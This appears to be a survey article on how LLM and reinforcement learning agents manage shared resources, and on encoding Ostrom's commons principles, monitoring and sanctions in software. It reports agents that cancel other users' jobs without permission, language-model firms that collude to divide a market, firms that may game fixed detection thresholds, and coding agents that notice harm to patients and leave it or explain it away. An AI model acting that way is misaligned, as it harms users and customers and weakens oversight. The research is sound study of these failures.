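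Piatti's team told each agent how much everyone could take before the resource would shrink, and groups survived four months longer on average. They intended this as a moral prompt, to make agents ask "what if everybody does that?" But the prompt also gave the agents the sustainable catch, so the experimenters had in effect counted the fish and worked out the cap for them. Silverio and colleagues concluded that this number accounted for most of the improvement.

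Payoffs matter too. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) had four equal agents draw on a pool of $120 that doubles in the same way. Five of the six models in the main comparison, including GPT-4o-mini, sustained the pool for all twelve rounds in every run. But this game also pays each agent a quarter of whatever the group leaves in the pool. An agent that takes another $3 earns 1 point but loses 0.75 points from its own share, so it gains only 0.25 points that round. In GovSim, agents earn nothing from the fish they leave until they catch them later.

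### Three possible causes

The agents could have emptied the lake for several reasons, and the outcome alone is not enough to tell which. They may have been short-sighted, in which case they would probably have overfished a lake of their own too. They may have valued the future but had no way to agree on how much each should take or to know that the others would hold back. Or their users may have wanted incompatible things, so that even patient, well-informed agents would have had to disappoint somebody.

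Each cause calls for a different remedy. If a single agent is shortsighted, a developer might train or instruct it to look further ahead. If agents fail to coordinate, they need something shared, such as a count of the stock or an agreed division. If users' interests conflict, someone has to decide who goes without. These causes are hard to separate in GovSim because its weaker models also did badly on simple questions about how the resource works. Later studies come closer to separating them.

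### Draining a shared battery

In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (July 2026) looked for the point at which restraint breaks down. In their experiment, four copies of one model each manage one user's electricity. Each user has 7.25 kilowatt-hours (kWh) to spare by day and needs 10 at night. Storing the whole surplus in a private battery still leaves each user 2.75 kWh short, or 11 kWh for the group. The agents can draw the missing electricity from a shared reserve, switch off some flexible demand, or leave the electricity grid to supply the shortfall.

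The reserve can hold *K* = 60 kWh and starts half full. When it contains *S*, it renews itself each round by

*rS*(1 − *S*/*K*).

Renewal is slow when the reserve is nearly empty or nearly full, and peaks at *rK*/4 when it is half full, where *r* is the regeneration rate and *K* is the reserve's capacity. The experimenters changed only *r*, which moved peak renewal from above the group's 11 kWh shortfall to below it. Heavy use also wears the reserve out and lowers *K*.

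Each agent's task was to keep its own user's electricity running. The prompt included a warning that heavy draws could reduce future capacity for everyone, but no instruction to protect the reserve. The agents could see the reserve's level and expected renewal, but they could not talk to each other or see what the others had drawn. They did not know that each run would last 24 rounds. The team ran every condition ten times.

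The table shows the reserve's average shortfall below half full over the run, as a fraction of the half-full level. A value of 0 means the reserve never closed a round below half full, and 1 would mean it was always empty. The last two columns show calculated results for selfish users who give less or more weight to the future.

| Peak renewal, kWh | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 | Selfish, less patient | Selfish, more patient |
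|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11.00 | 0 | 0.005 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10.00 | 0.132 | 0.241 | 0.355 | 0.356 | 0 |
| 9.17 | 0.394 | 0.455 | 0.576 | 0.582 | 0 |

The reserve held as long as renewal could cover the shortfall, but all three models overdrew it once renewal fell short. In the scarcest condition, the agents practically emptied the reserve in 29 of 30 runs, on average between rounds 14 and 20. An empty reserve does not renew itself, and the agents never put in enough of their own energy to restore it. More than nine tenths of the electricity the agents had to take from the grid came in the second half of the run.

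The agents could have avoided this by drawing slightly less energy. With peak renewal at 9.17 kWh, the group needed to cut its draw by about 1.83 kWh per round. That is less than half a kilowatt-hour for each agent, out of a nightly demand of 10 kWh, plus a little more as the reserve wore out.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues call the depletion "self-defeating" because the agents that drained the reserve later went short themselves. To check whether selfishness made this inevitable, they calculated what users would do if each cared only about its own service and valued service one round ahead at a fraction γ of service now. These selfish users preserve the reserve at γ = 0.95, where service ten rounds ahead counts for about 60 per cent as much as service now, but drain it at γ = 0.90, where it counts for about 35 per cent. The AI agents' results resemble those of selfish users with γ between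 0.90 and 0.92.

Unlike Hardin's herdsman, these agents did badly even by a selfish standard, if that standard gives enough weight to the future. This points towards short-sightedness, although the paper's title calls the result a coordination failure. In the calculation, selfish users who look far enough ahead hold back without any agreement. But the calculation assumes that each user has settled on a good response to the others, while the real agents had to guess what the others would do. The experimenters say that limited planning, a poor grasp of how the reserve renews and failure to coordinate could all produce this pattern. Giving a single agent its own reserve would help separate these explanations, but every run had four agents.

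More reasoning did not reliably reduce the shortfall. In the scarcest condition, it cut Gemini's from 0.455 to 0.102 but made no significant difference for the other two models. All three models are small or inexpensive, and the study tried only one prompt.

### Dividing the catch without talking

*Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, September 2026) provides better evidence that coordination matters. In its experiment, groups of five copies of a 2026 model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, played GovSim without any discussion. With an ordinary prompt, the groups survived an average of 26.5 per cent of the twelve rounds, or about three rounds. So newer models can still ruin GovSim's resources when they cannot talk.

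Asking each agent to predict the others' actions and respond to them raised survival only slightly, to 32 per cent. An agent that expects the others to harvest heavily has a reason to harvest first. One of the more elaborate prediction methods did worse than no prediction, and another raised survival to 46.5 per cent.

Yuan and colleagues wrote a prompt that has each agent work out a division of the resource that every other agent could also work out, then take only the share that goes with its label, from A0 to A4. Survival rose to 85 per cent, or about ten rounds, although the agents still exchanged no messages. In a variant without the step in which agents check whether their claims overlap, the agents divided up the whole stock instead of the sustainable catch, and survival fell to 58 per cent.

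The model and its goals were the same throughout, so a large part of the failure came from the lack of a common plan. But the prompt also included an instruction to treat the resource as something to divide, which is a kind of rule. The method also works best when all the agents reason alike, because agents from different companies might each work out a different sensible division.

### When users copy whoever earns most

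If users choose how their agents behave, they may come to favour selfish ones. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied this by having models write strategies in advance. Each model received the rules of a game and an instruction to be either collective or selfish. It described a strategy in words, then turned it into a short program. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini together wrote 9,216 programs for three games. Because the programs run without further calls to the model, the researchers could test groups of up to 256.

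In the common-pool game, *n* players share a stock for 20 rounds. Each round, a player takes either a restrained 1/(2*n*) of the stock or twice that. If everyone is restrained, the stock recovers fully. If everyone takes double in even one round, the stock is permanently depleted. Players know how many others were restrained in the previous round, but not which ones.

The game's growth rule makes large groups dangerous. Starting from a full stock, one greedy player in a group of 4 leaves the next round's stock about 16 per cent smaller. In a group of 64, the loss is less than 1 per cent, so the greedy player does itself little harm.

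Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users, each with a choice of model and attitude. After a set of games, each user compared earnings with a random other user and sometimes copied that user's choice. The chance of copying was 50 per cent if the two had earned the same, and rose to at most 73 per cent if the other user had earned more. This was repeated for 2,000 generations. The table gives the average results at the end, with welfare measured from the worst possible total (0 per cent) to the best (100 per cent).

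| | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common-pool resource | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |
| Public good | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Preventing a shared disaster | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |

Small groups do better partly because some consist entirely of collective players. These groups earn so much that others copy them. In a group of 64, selfish players are nearly always present and benefit from the restraint of the others. Hardin objected to appeals to conscience for this reason.

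Better instructions alone would not solve this problem. Groups made up entirely of collective programs from Claude or GPT did well at every size, though Gemini's reached only half the possible welfare in groups of 64. Even when the collective programs did well, users had a reason to stop choosing them. The simulation leaves out much that might help, including communication, reputations and users who care about more than earnings. It shows where imitation could lead without institutions, but doesn't predict what real users will do.

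### One agent for everyone, or one each

The studies described so far use games. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested agents on more ordinary work, in four settings where several people need the same thing. It compared a single agent that serves all the users, called a coordinator, with a team in which each user has a separate agent. In most team runs, the agents could message each other.

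In the first setting, between 4 and 16 researchers share an overnight budget of tokens, the units of text by which AI companies measure and charge for use. Each researcher gives their agent a list of jobs, and the budget can't cover them all. In one scenario, four researchers have 92 jobs that need 288 million tokens, but the budget is 100 million. An agent can infer which jobs matter most from the deadlines and consequences mentioned in the users' messages. In the second setting, four programmers want their code changes merged before a release, but there isn't time to test all of them. In the third, a fully booked clinic has to fit in urgent patients by moving routine appointments.

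| | Coordinator, Opus 5 | Team, Opus 5 | Coordinator, Sonnet 5 | Team, Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget: value of finished jobs, % of best possible | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Code changes: value merged, % of best possible | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic: urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked, % | 84 | 71 | 74 | 65 |

Without messages, teams of Anthropic's Claude models Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 reached only 7 and 2 per cent on the token budget. In the fourth setting, where agents arrange a group meal or trip, the coordinator met one user's special request about twice as often as the teams did.

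When the commons was a token budget, many agents in the larger teams did nothing. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 per cent. For GPT-5.6-sol, an OpenAI model, it fell from 82 to 25 per cent. Larger teams also spent more of the budget on jobs they never finished.

Other agents went too far, cancelling or shrinking other users' jobs without permission. GPT and Qwen agents did this between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, Sonnet 5 agents did it 0.59 times, and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this kind of interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, probably because an agent was at least setting priorities, though users who lost their jobs in the queue would probably not see it as an improvement. Another language model judged whether the jobs' owners had consented, and the experimenters did not check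 its judgements against people's.

### What fixed the teams

For the token budget, Paliskara and colleagues added a team lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own. In some versions only the lead could start or stop jobs, while in others it could only advise. Teams with either kind of lead beat the leaderless teams at every size. When the experimenters told the lead to rank jobs by value, groups of 4 and 8 even beat the coordinator.

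Teams with clear priorities sometimes did about as well without a lead as with one. Teams merging code had largely ignored the relative value of the changes. They reached 97 per cent of the best possible value when a lead and all the agents knew the release manager's order of priority and the lead dropped the last change in that order at the start. Without a lead, Opus 5 agents did about as well when given only the order, and Sonnet 5 agents did so when also told to drop the last change.

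In the clinic, the agents needed firmer instructions more than better information. Opus 5 teams failed some urgent patients whose details had arrived over several calls. In 80 per cent of these failures, one agent had all the details by the end of the run, but no agent had made the booking. The experimenters then told every agent to book urgent patients for the same day, to act on information from other callers and to finish the booking before ending the call. Success rose to 95 per cent for Opus 5 and 92 per cent for Sonnet 5, higher than the coordinators had achieved without these instructions. Messaging also helped less than in Ostrom's laboratory. For most of the models, teams that couldn't message did at least as well as teams that could, perhaps because all the agents could already read the shared patient notes.

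For group meals and trips, allowing only a lead agent to check out worked no better than rerunning the task. The users' special requests nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but it often paid before reading them. When the software blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, 73 per cent of previously failed Opus 5 runs succeeded, compared with 46 per cent on a simple rerun.

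These fixes suggest that missing coordination caused much of the gap. The coordinators faced the same conflicting wishes from users and still did better. The teams mostly lacked an order of priority, someone responsible for applying it, or a step that made agents read before acting.

### The case for a single allocator

If one agent does better than many, perhaps AI agents don't need to govern themselves. Central allocation resembles Hardin's state control, but the usual objection, that a distant official knows too little, is weaker when one agent can read every request in seconds. The energy study's calculations also include a planner that acts for all four users, and at γ = 0.95 it keeps the reserve healthy in every condition. Splitting up work can be a handicap even when all the agents have the same goal. *Worse Together* cites a comparison of 260 set-ups, published as *Capable language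 models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), as evidence that coordination lowers accuracy on tasks whose steps must be done in order.

However, the coordinators in *Worse Together* had advantages they might not have elsewhere. The experimenters had already decided what each job was worth, and the users described their needs honestly. Real users who know that a coordinator ranks jobs by urgency have a reason to call everything urgent. The coordinator must then judge whom to believe, and somebody must decide whether a student's deadline matters more than a professor's. The coordinator can carry out that decision, but users may not accept it as right. When agents from separate companies meet on a public website, there may be nobody who can appoint a coordinator.

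*Worse Together* also compares the coordinator with teams that had no institution, so it doesn't test self-governance. A fairer comparison would be with a team that sets and enforces its own priorities. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) found, in a version of GovSim, that agents that write their own laws can do better than agents without any, at least when fish are plentiful.

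The two approaches can be combined, since users could elect a team lead as Valencia's farmers elect a syndic. *CoopEval* tested related arrangements in more than 50,000 simulated interactions among six AI models. Binding contracts between agents, and automated mediators that decide for them, recovered most of the benefit of full cooperation.

Borah tested giving power to an agent that has a stake in the resource but, unlike a syndic, answers to nobody. In these versions of the $120 game, three agents draw first, and a fourth sees what they took before drawing. The fourth agent is either a "boss", which can take at most $30 a round like the others, or a "king", which can take everything that is left. Averaged over six models, the share of runs that lasted twelve rounds was 53 per cent lower with a boss than among equals, and 77 per cent lower with a king. GPT-5 kept the pool alive in all five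 runs as a boss and in none as a king.

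## How have the principles been written into software?

Computer scientists noticed Hardin's problem in their own systems decades before anyone built agents on language models. In *The Tragedy of the Commons and Distributed AI Systems*, Turner (1993) warned that rational agents who share a resource and use it near its capacity will ruin it, whether they are herdsmen or AI programs. The remedies he discussed included conventions, private ownership and Hardin's "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon". *Social Dilemmas in Computational Ecosystems* added that giving all the programs one overall goal does not remove the problem, because each still acts on local information that may be late or wrong.

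Turner hoped that experiments with such programs would also help people manage fisheries and rainforests. In *Axiomatisation of Socio-Economic Principles for Self-Organising Institutions* (2012), Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis instead used what Ostrom had learned from fisheries and canals to write rules for programs.

### Six principles as logical rules

The software versions of the principles were meant for systems such as power grids and vehicle networks, where decisions are needed faster than people can make them and no single owner controls all the agents. Agents may break the rules on purpose or by mistake, so the rules must also cover what happens after a violation.

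Pitt and his co-authors distinguish what an agent can physically do, what the rules permit and what the agent has the power to do. Anyone can say "I now pronounce you married", but the words marry a couple only if the right official says them. Similarly, an agent under a penalty can still request water, but the request has no effect. It can also take the water anyway, and a monitor may then report it.

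They wrote the rules in the Event Calculus, a logic in which events make facts start or stop being true. For example, when a gatekeeper admits an agent, "this agent is a member" becomes true and stays true until somebody excludes the agent. From a list of past events, a program can work out who holds which role and what each agent may do. One rule gives an agent the power to request a share if it is a member, has not already made a request this round and is not under a penalty.

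| Principle | How the rules represent it |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | A gatekeeper admits applicants, either by fixed conditions or at its own discretion |
| Rules fit local conditions | An agent called the head shares out the resource by a method that can change, such as a queue or equal rations |
| Collective choice | Members vote on the method, and the head must declare the result that follows from the votes |
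| Monitoring | The head appoints a member to report the level of the resource and anyone who takes too much |
| Graduated sanctions | Each offence raises a counter; the first costs the agent its power to make requests for a while, and later ones can cost it its membership |
| Cheap conflict resolution | A penalised member can appeal to the head, who may cancel the penalty and the offence |

The simulation left out the other two principles. It had no outside authority that could challenge the agents' right to organise, and the team left nested layers for later work.

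### Keeping a pool alive for 500 rounds

To test the rules, Pitt and colleagues simulated a pool that holds up to 10,000 units and partly refills every round. The refill rate changes every 50 rounds, from more than 45 per cent of the maximum in good periods to 35 per cent or less in bad ones. A hundred members each ask for about 50 units in nine rounds out of ten. Together they ask for about 4,500 units a round, more than the pool gains in a bad period. Another 20 agents are outsiders with no right to the resource, but half of them take some anyway.

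Members vote every round. They choose a queue when the pool is more than about three quarters full and choose rations when it is lower. In runs without voting, an outside authority chooses in the same way, but only every 50 rounds.

In the harder runs, half the members may take up to 20 per cent more than their allocation, and a few others take the wrong amount by mistake. The monitor checks a tenth of the members each round. Under graduated sanctions, an offender is barred from making requests, first for 5 rounds, then 10, then 15, and after that is expelled. Without graduated sanctions, a member is expelled for its first reported offence.

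The table shows the results of 100 runs of each version as the team added principles. The last column gives the total agents took from the pool, for which the theoretical maximum is about 2,002 thousand units.

| Members | Principles in force | Result | Units taken, thousands |
|---|---|---|---|
| All obey | Boundaries | All pools empty by about round 140 | 597 |
| All obey | Boundaries and fit | A fifth of the pools last more than twice as long | 780 |
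| All obey | Boundaries, fit and voting | All pools survive | 1,993 |
| Half overuse, some make mistakes | The same three | Four fifths empty before round 140, the rest soon after round 300 | 765 |
| Half overuse, some make mistakes | Monitoring added | Very few empty, but well over 50 agents expelled | 1,000 |
| Half overuse, some make mistakes | Graduated sanctions added | No pools empty | 1,537 |
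| Half overuse, some make mistakes | Appeals added | Very few empty; more members stay | 1,581 |

Expelling agents for a first offence saved most of the pools by removing their users, including some who had only made a mistake. Graduated sanctions kept more members and gave deliberate offenders a chance to change their behaviour. Appeals corrected more mistakes but also let some deliberate offenders go unpunished, which probably explains why a few pools emptied again.

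Monitoring could also ruin a pool. Each check used 50 units from the pool, so checking a tenth of the members used 500 units a round, a ninth of what the members asked for. When every member was honest, all 100 pools survived without monitoring but ran out before round 150 with these checks. When half the members overused the resource and nobody made mistakes, the same checks saved 70 of the 100 pools, while checking only one member in a hundred saved none. The right amount of monitoring therefore depends on how honest the members are, which is hard to know without monitoring them. Törbel avoided this problem because the cows had to be counted anyway, so monitoring took little extra work.

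Pitt and colleagues conclude that the principles are "necessary and sufficient" for lasting institutions of this kind, which is a stronger claim than their results support. Honest members did well without monitoring, penalties or appeals, and the simulation left out two of the eight principles. Members could vote to change the method every round, while the outside authority could change it only every 50, so an authority that reacted as quickly might have done just as well. The simulation shows that the six principles it included can work together in code, but the programmers decided in advance how agents could respond to a penalty, and real agents might respond to the principles differently.

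### Agents that learn by trial and error

Other researchers let agents work out their own behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a program starts by acting at random and gradually does more of whatever earns it rewards. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) had twelve such agents collect apples on a grid. An apple is more likely to grow back when others remain nearby. The chance per step is 10 per cent with more than four nearby, 1 per cent with one or two, and zero with none. Once agents pick an area clean, it therefore stays bare until the game restarts. The agents could not talk, but each could fire a beam that removed another agent from the game for 25 steps.

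An agent playing alone learned to leave enough apples for more to grow, which suggests that short-sightedness was not the main problem for these agents. The shared-battery experiment lacked this comparison. In a group, the agents did well for about 900 games because they were still too clumsy to do much damage. Then they became efficient and began stripping the grid about halfway through each game. At the worst point, they collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random.

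After about 1,500 games the harvest began to recover, because the agents had learned to shoot their rivals with a beam. This always kept some agents out of the game, so fewer were picking apples and the apples could grow back. The total harvest eventually rose slightly above its original level. When the researchers disabled the beam, the agents used the apples much less sustainably.

In another version, only one of the twelve agents had the beam. It drove the others out of one part of the grid, harvested that part sustainably and collected more than they did. When walls made some areas easy to defend and all the agents had beams, the first agent to learn to guard an area could take most of the apples for a long time.

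This is closer to Hardin's private ownership than to Ostrom's self-government. The agents had no agreed limit, and they removed competitors rather than rule-breakers. By late in training, each agent did better by shooting the beam whatever the others did, but the group would have done best if seven agents had not used it. Perolat and colleagues point out that their agents, unlike people, couldn't bargain, build consensus or appeal to an official.

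Agents can also learn to enforce a rule that somebody else has chosen. In the experiment in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020), agents searched for berries, one kind of which was poisonous. The poison acted slowly, so the agents had trouble connecting the illness with the berry. When eating the berry was taboo, other agents punished anyone who ate it. The punishment came sooner than the illness, so agents learned to avoid the berry more easily.

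The researchers then added a taboo against a harmless berry. This pointless rule helped agents learn faster and more reliably to punish violations and obey the taboos, and it improved results in the middle stages of training. The final paper, *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022), attributes the benefit to extra practice at enforcement. The experiment doesn't show that agents would choose useful rules themselves, since the researchers chose both taboos. It also didn't test overuse, because the poison harmed the agent that ate it rather than the group.

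### From a sentence to a penalty

Language-model agents can read a rule in ordinary words, but a program that enforces it still needs to know exactly when it applies and what to do if someone breaks it. Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom published a grammar for breaking rules into such parts in 1995. It originally had five parts, and later versions added the object. The fishing rule from Alanya fits it like this:

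| Part | Question | Alanya's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute | Who? | The crew of any licensed boat |
| Deontic | Must, may or must not? | must |
| Aim | Do what? | set its nets at |
| Object | To what? | the site assigned to it that day |
| Condition | When? | from September to May, |
| Or else | What happens otherwise? | or else the crew whose turn it is will defend the site, with the other fishers' support. |

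Without the last part, the sentence is still an instruction, but it has no penalty for a crew that ignores it. That part is also the hardest to turn into code here, because the code must specify an action, whereas fishers already know what it means to defend a site.

Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, propose putting this kind of detail into a governance graph. The graph lists an agent's possible standings, such as "active" or "fined", and the events that move the agent from one to another. Everyone can read the graph, and it works without access to the AI model's internals. The researchers aim to make obeying the rules the agent's best option, even if the agent cares only about its own goal.

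Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in a companion paper with the same main title, express this aim as a condition. Let Δπ be the extra profit per round from breaking the rule, *p* the chance that the evidence leads to a penalty, and *S* the expected size of that penalty. Breaking the rule doesn't pay if

*pS* ≥ Δπ.

They tested the idea on collusion between two firms run by language models. Each firm decides how much of two products to make, and a product's price falls as the firms make more of it. The set-up comes from an earlier experiment by Lin and colleagues, in which firms with different costs soon divided the market between them, though nobody had told them to collude and they could not talk to each other.

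Dividing the market is tempting because, in that earlier experiment, it raises each firm's profit by about 356 a round, at the customers' expense. The price of each product is 100 minus half the total output, and each firm can make one product for 40 a unit and the other for 50. If both firms make both products and each chooses its most profitable output given the other's, together they make about 73 units of each, the price is about 63, and each firm earns about 1,444 a round. If each makes only its cheaper product, it can sell 60 units at 70 and earn 1,800.

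The graph has four main standings: active, warned, fined and suspended. A detection program checks the firms' published output for signs of collusion, such as each firm specialising in one product. A second program changes a firm's standing only when the graph allows it, and records every step in a permanent log. Fines start at 35 per cent of the round's profit and rise to 75 and then 100 per cent, with a minimum of $200. Firms can return to good standing by competing again.

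In the example, the lowest fine would be 630, which would cancel the gain from dividing the market if a firm expected to pay it in at least 56 per cent of rounds. With a fine of 100 per cent, that threshold would fall to about 20 per cent of rounds.

### Written rules against enforced ones

The team compared markets with no rules, markets where each firm's instructions included a ban on collusion, and markets with the governance graph. They ran each version 90 times, using GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, alone and in pairs. They rated collusion from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe), based on how far the firms specialised and how far one firm dominated each product.

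| | No rules | Written ban only | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion rating | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

Enforcement reduced collusion in all six combinations of models. The written ban had mixed effects. Grok-4 Fast's average rating fell from 3.20 to 2.40, but GPT-5 Mini's rose from 2.93 to 3.60.

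In the POLIS study, by contrast, a detailed written rule was enough to stop agents from sending out restricted files. One likely reason for the difference is that sending a file is a single act that an agent can recognise and avoid, while dividing a market happens over many rounds through both firms' choices, each of which can look like ordinary business. The firms also had instructions to maximise profit, which conflicted with the ban.

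The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of penalties, however. Firms under the graph also received a notice every round about their standing and how to recover it, while the written ban never changed. Some of the improvement may have come from this feedback. A version with notices but no fines would help separate the two effects.

The threat of penalties did not stop all violations either. The system issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and took action in 81 of the 90 runs. It also monitored some of the same signs the researchers used to measure collusion, so firms may have learned to avoid those signs while cooperating in other ways. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms could game fixed thresholds like these.

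This market is almost the reverse of a commons. The two firms gain by restraining their output together, as fishers gain by restraining their catch, but the firms' restraint harms customers. The experiment used monitoring and graduated sanctions to break up cooperation, so it can't show whether the same graph would help agents share a lake, though the team expects the design to transfer to shared resources.

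### What was easy to code and what was not

Boundaries, voting and sanctions were easy to put into code because computers already did similar things. A list of members is much like the list of people who may open a file, votes only need to be counted, and a scale of penalties needs a count of violations and a table of penalties. In *Self-Governing Multi-Agent Systems*, Pitt and Mertzani (2024) match each of the first six principles to an existing technique, such as access control for boundaries and automated dispute resolution for appeals.

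Pitt's simulation and the market experiment only partly solved monitoring. A rule that a monitor must report overuse is simple to write, but the monitor has to be able to see the overuse. The simulation gave the monitor perfect information about every member it checked, and the market experiment used output figures that were already public.

Local fit was harder to program. The fishers of Alanya had to invent their rotation, whereas Pitt's agents chose between a queue and rations. The programmers had written both options and decided when agents would prefer each one. Pitt's monitoring results also show why fit cannot be a fixed setting, since the same checks saved some pools and emptied others. He and his co-authors concluded that an institution would need to learn about its members and surroundings.

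Pitt and Mertzani raise a different difficulty with letting agents rewrite their rules freely, citing the philosopher Peter Suber's argument that any system of rules with unlimited power to change itself will end in contradiction or paradox. They leave open whether this applies to software institutions. Pitt avoided the question in his simulation by fixing the head and some voting rules in advance.

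An institution cannot give itself outside recognition through code. Members may vote for rations, but whoever runs the server can overrule them or switch the program off, much as officials at Mawelle overrode the fishers. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats recognition as a legal question of whether the law accepts trusts, cooperatives, foundations and licences as ways for a group to govern itself.

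Nested layers raise a similar problem, because they concern how institutions relate to each other. Pitt and Mertzani give the example of rice farmers in Bali. When water is short, neighbouring groups do better if they plant at different times, but they control pests better if they plant together and leave their fields empty together. Water temples coordinate areas larger than one farming group but smaller than a whole river catchment, and coordinating at that scale produced the highest yields. A program for a single group could not find that balance.

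Legitimacy, meaning that members accept the rules and the people who apply them as rightful, is harder still to program. Code can check whether the head announced the correct result of a vote, but not whether the members think the head should have the job. In Pitt's simulation, the head imposes penalties and also decides appeals against them, which many people would consider unfair, but the agents had no way to object. In the market experiment, the researchers wrote all the rules and the firms had no vote. That is reasonable for a ban on cartels, which protects customers from the firms, but it leaves out the collective choice that Ostrom found in lasting commons.

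## Do monitoring and sanctions work on AI agents?

The programmers built monitoring into both Pitt's simulation and the market experiment. In the simulation, the monitor always checked the members it was supposed to check, and in the market experiment, a detection program read the output of every round. But agents built on language models can often choose whether to look beyond their own task, and experiments with teams of agents suggest that they frequently don't.

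### When nobody has the job of checking

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had agents write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The agents' goals were to catch at least 95 per cent of the cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program can meet both goals, because 28 of the 100 patients in the test have sepsis and the budget covers treatment for only 14. Catching 95 per cent of the cases means treating at least 27 patients, which raises the average cost to at least $1,445.

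The researchers compared a single agent with a team of nine running on the same model, in which a project manager divided the work into eight parts and eight coders wrote one part each. The single agent's balance between safety and cost was the standard. The teams' programs caught a smaller share of cases than the single agent's. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models in the study, 36 for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

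More capable models don't always have larger gaps. In a second task, agents wrote a program to recommend popular news articles without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, 3 points, while the other models' gaps were between 12 and 17. An operator therefore can't tell from one agent's behaviour how a team of the same agents will behave.

Another model read the agents' logs to find out why the teams did worse. It recorded whether any agent tested the finished program on real data, noticed that the program was harming patients, and tried to fix it. Mythos Preview teams did each of these less often than the single agent. Some agents that noticed the harm left the problem to another agent or explained it away.

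If this explains the gap, the gap should shrink when we compare runs with the same record of testing, noticing and fixing. The table shows how much larger a share of sepsis cases each arrangement caught than an ordinary team did, in percentage points, before and after that adjustment.

| | Gain over an ordinary team | Gain after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
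| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

Most of the single agent's advantage disappears. The manager's safety document, which states the safety goals for the whole system, seems to work differently. It didn't lead to more testing, so it probably made the coders more cautious in their own parts.

The adjustment is weaker evidence than an experiment that forced some teams to test. The model that read the logs also knew how each run had ended, which may have influenced its judgements, although it had to quote evidence for each one. In the news task, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

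### Free-riding without a motive

This resembles second-order free-riding, because a test of the whole program benefits the entire team and each agent can leave it to another. But these agents gained nothing for themselves by leaving it, unlike a villager who gets a night's sleep by leaving guard duty to his neighbours. They mostly stayed within the part the manager had assigned them, which is usually what a developer wants. Srinivasan and colleagues call the result diffusion of responsibility, a term psychologists use for bystanders who each assume somebody else will help.

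The remedies that worked fit this explanation. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system did not reliably help, and neither did having agents review each other's work. Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked well for three of the five models. Combining a lead with a safety document was the most reliable, though Opus 4.6 teams with both still scored 8 points lower than the single agent on the news task. In a third set of tasks, Opus 4.1 teams wrote proposals for consulting clients, some of whom wanted help with tasks such as evading sanctions. Teams with an independent ethics lead scored higher on ethics than a single agent.

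Appointing a monitor was therefore enough, without offering it a share of the fines like the one informers received in Spain. That is encouraging for an operator that runs a whole team, but we can't tell from it what would happen among agents with competing users. An agent that monitors a shared token budget might overlook its own user's excess. These teams never faced that problem, which the communities Ostrom studied addressed by holding monitors accountable.

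### Agents that prefer rewards

Sanctions also depend on someone being willing to bear their cost. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) adapted the experiment in which Gürerk and his colleagues let people choose between a community with sanctions and one without. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds under much the same rules. The fund again multiplied contributions by 1.6, and each token spent on punishment took three from its target.

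If everyone joins in, each agent has to spend very little to make free-riding unprofitable. When all seven agents are in the group with sanctions, a member that contributes nothing instead of 20 tokens gains about 15.4 tokens, but it loses 18 if each of the other six spends one token on punishing it.

The agents rarely did this. The table compares some of them with the people in the original experiment. The human figure for joining the group with sanctions is from the final round.

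| | Average contribution, of 20 | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 |

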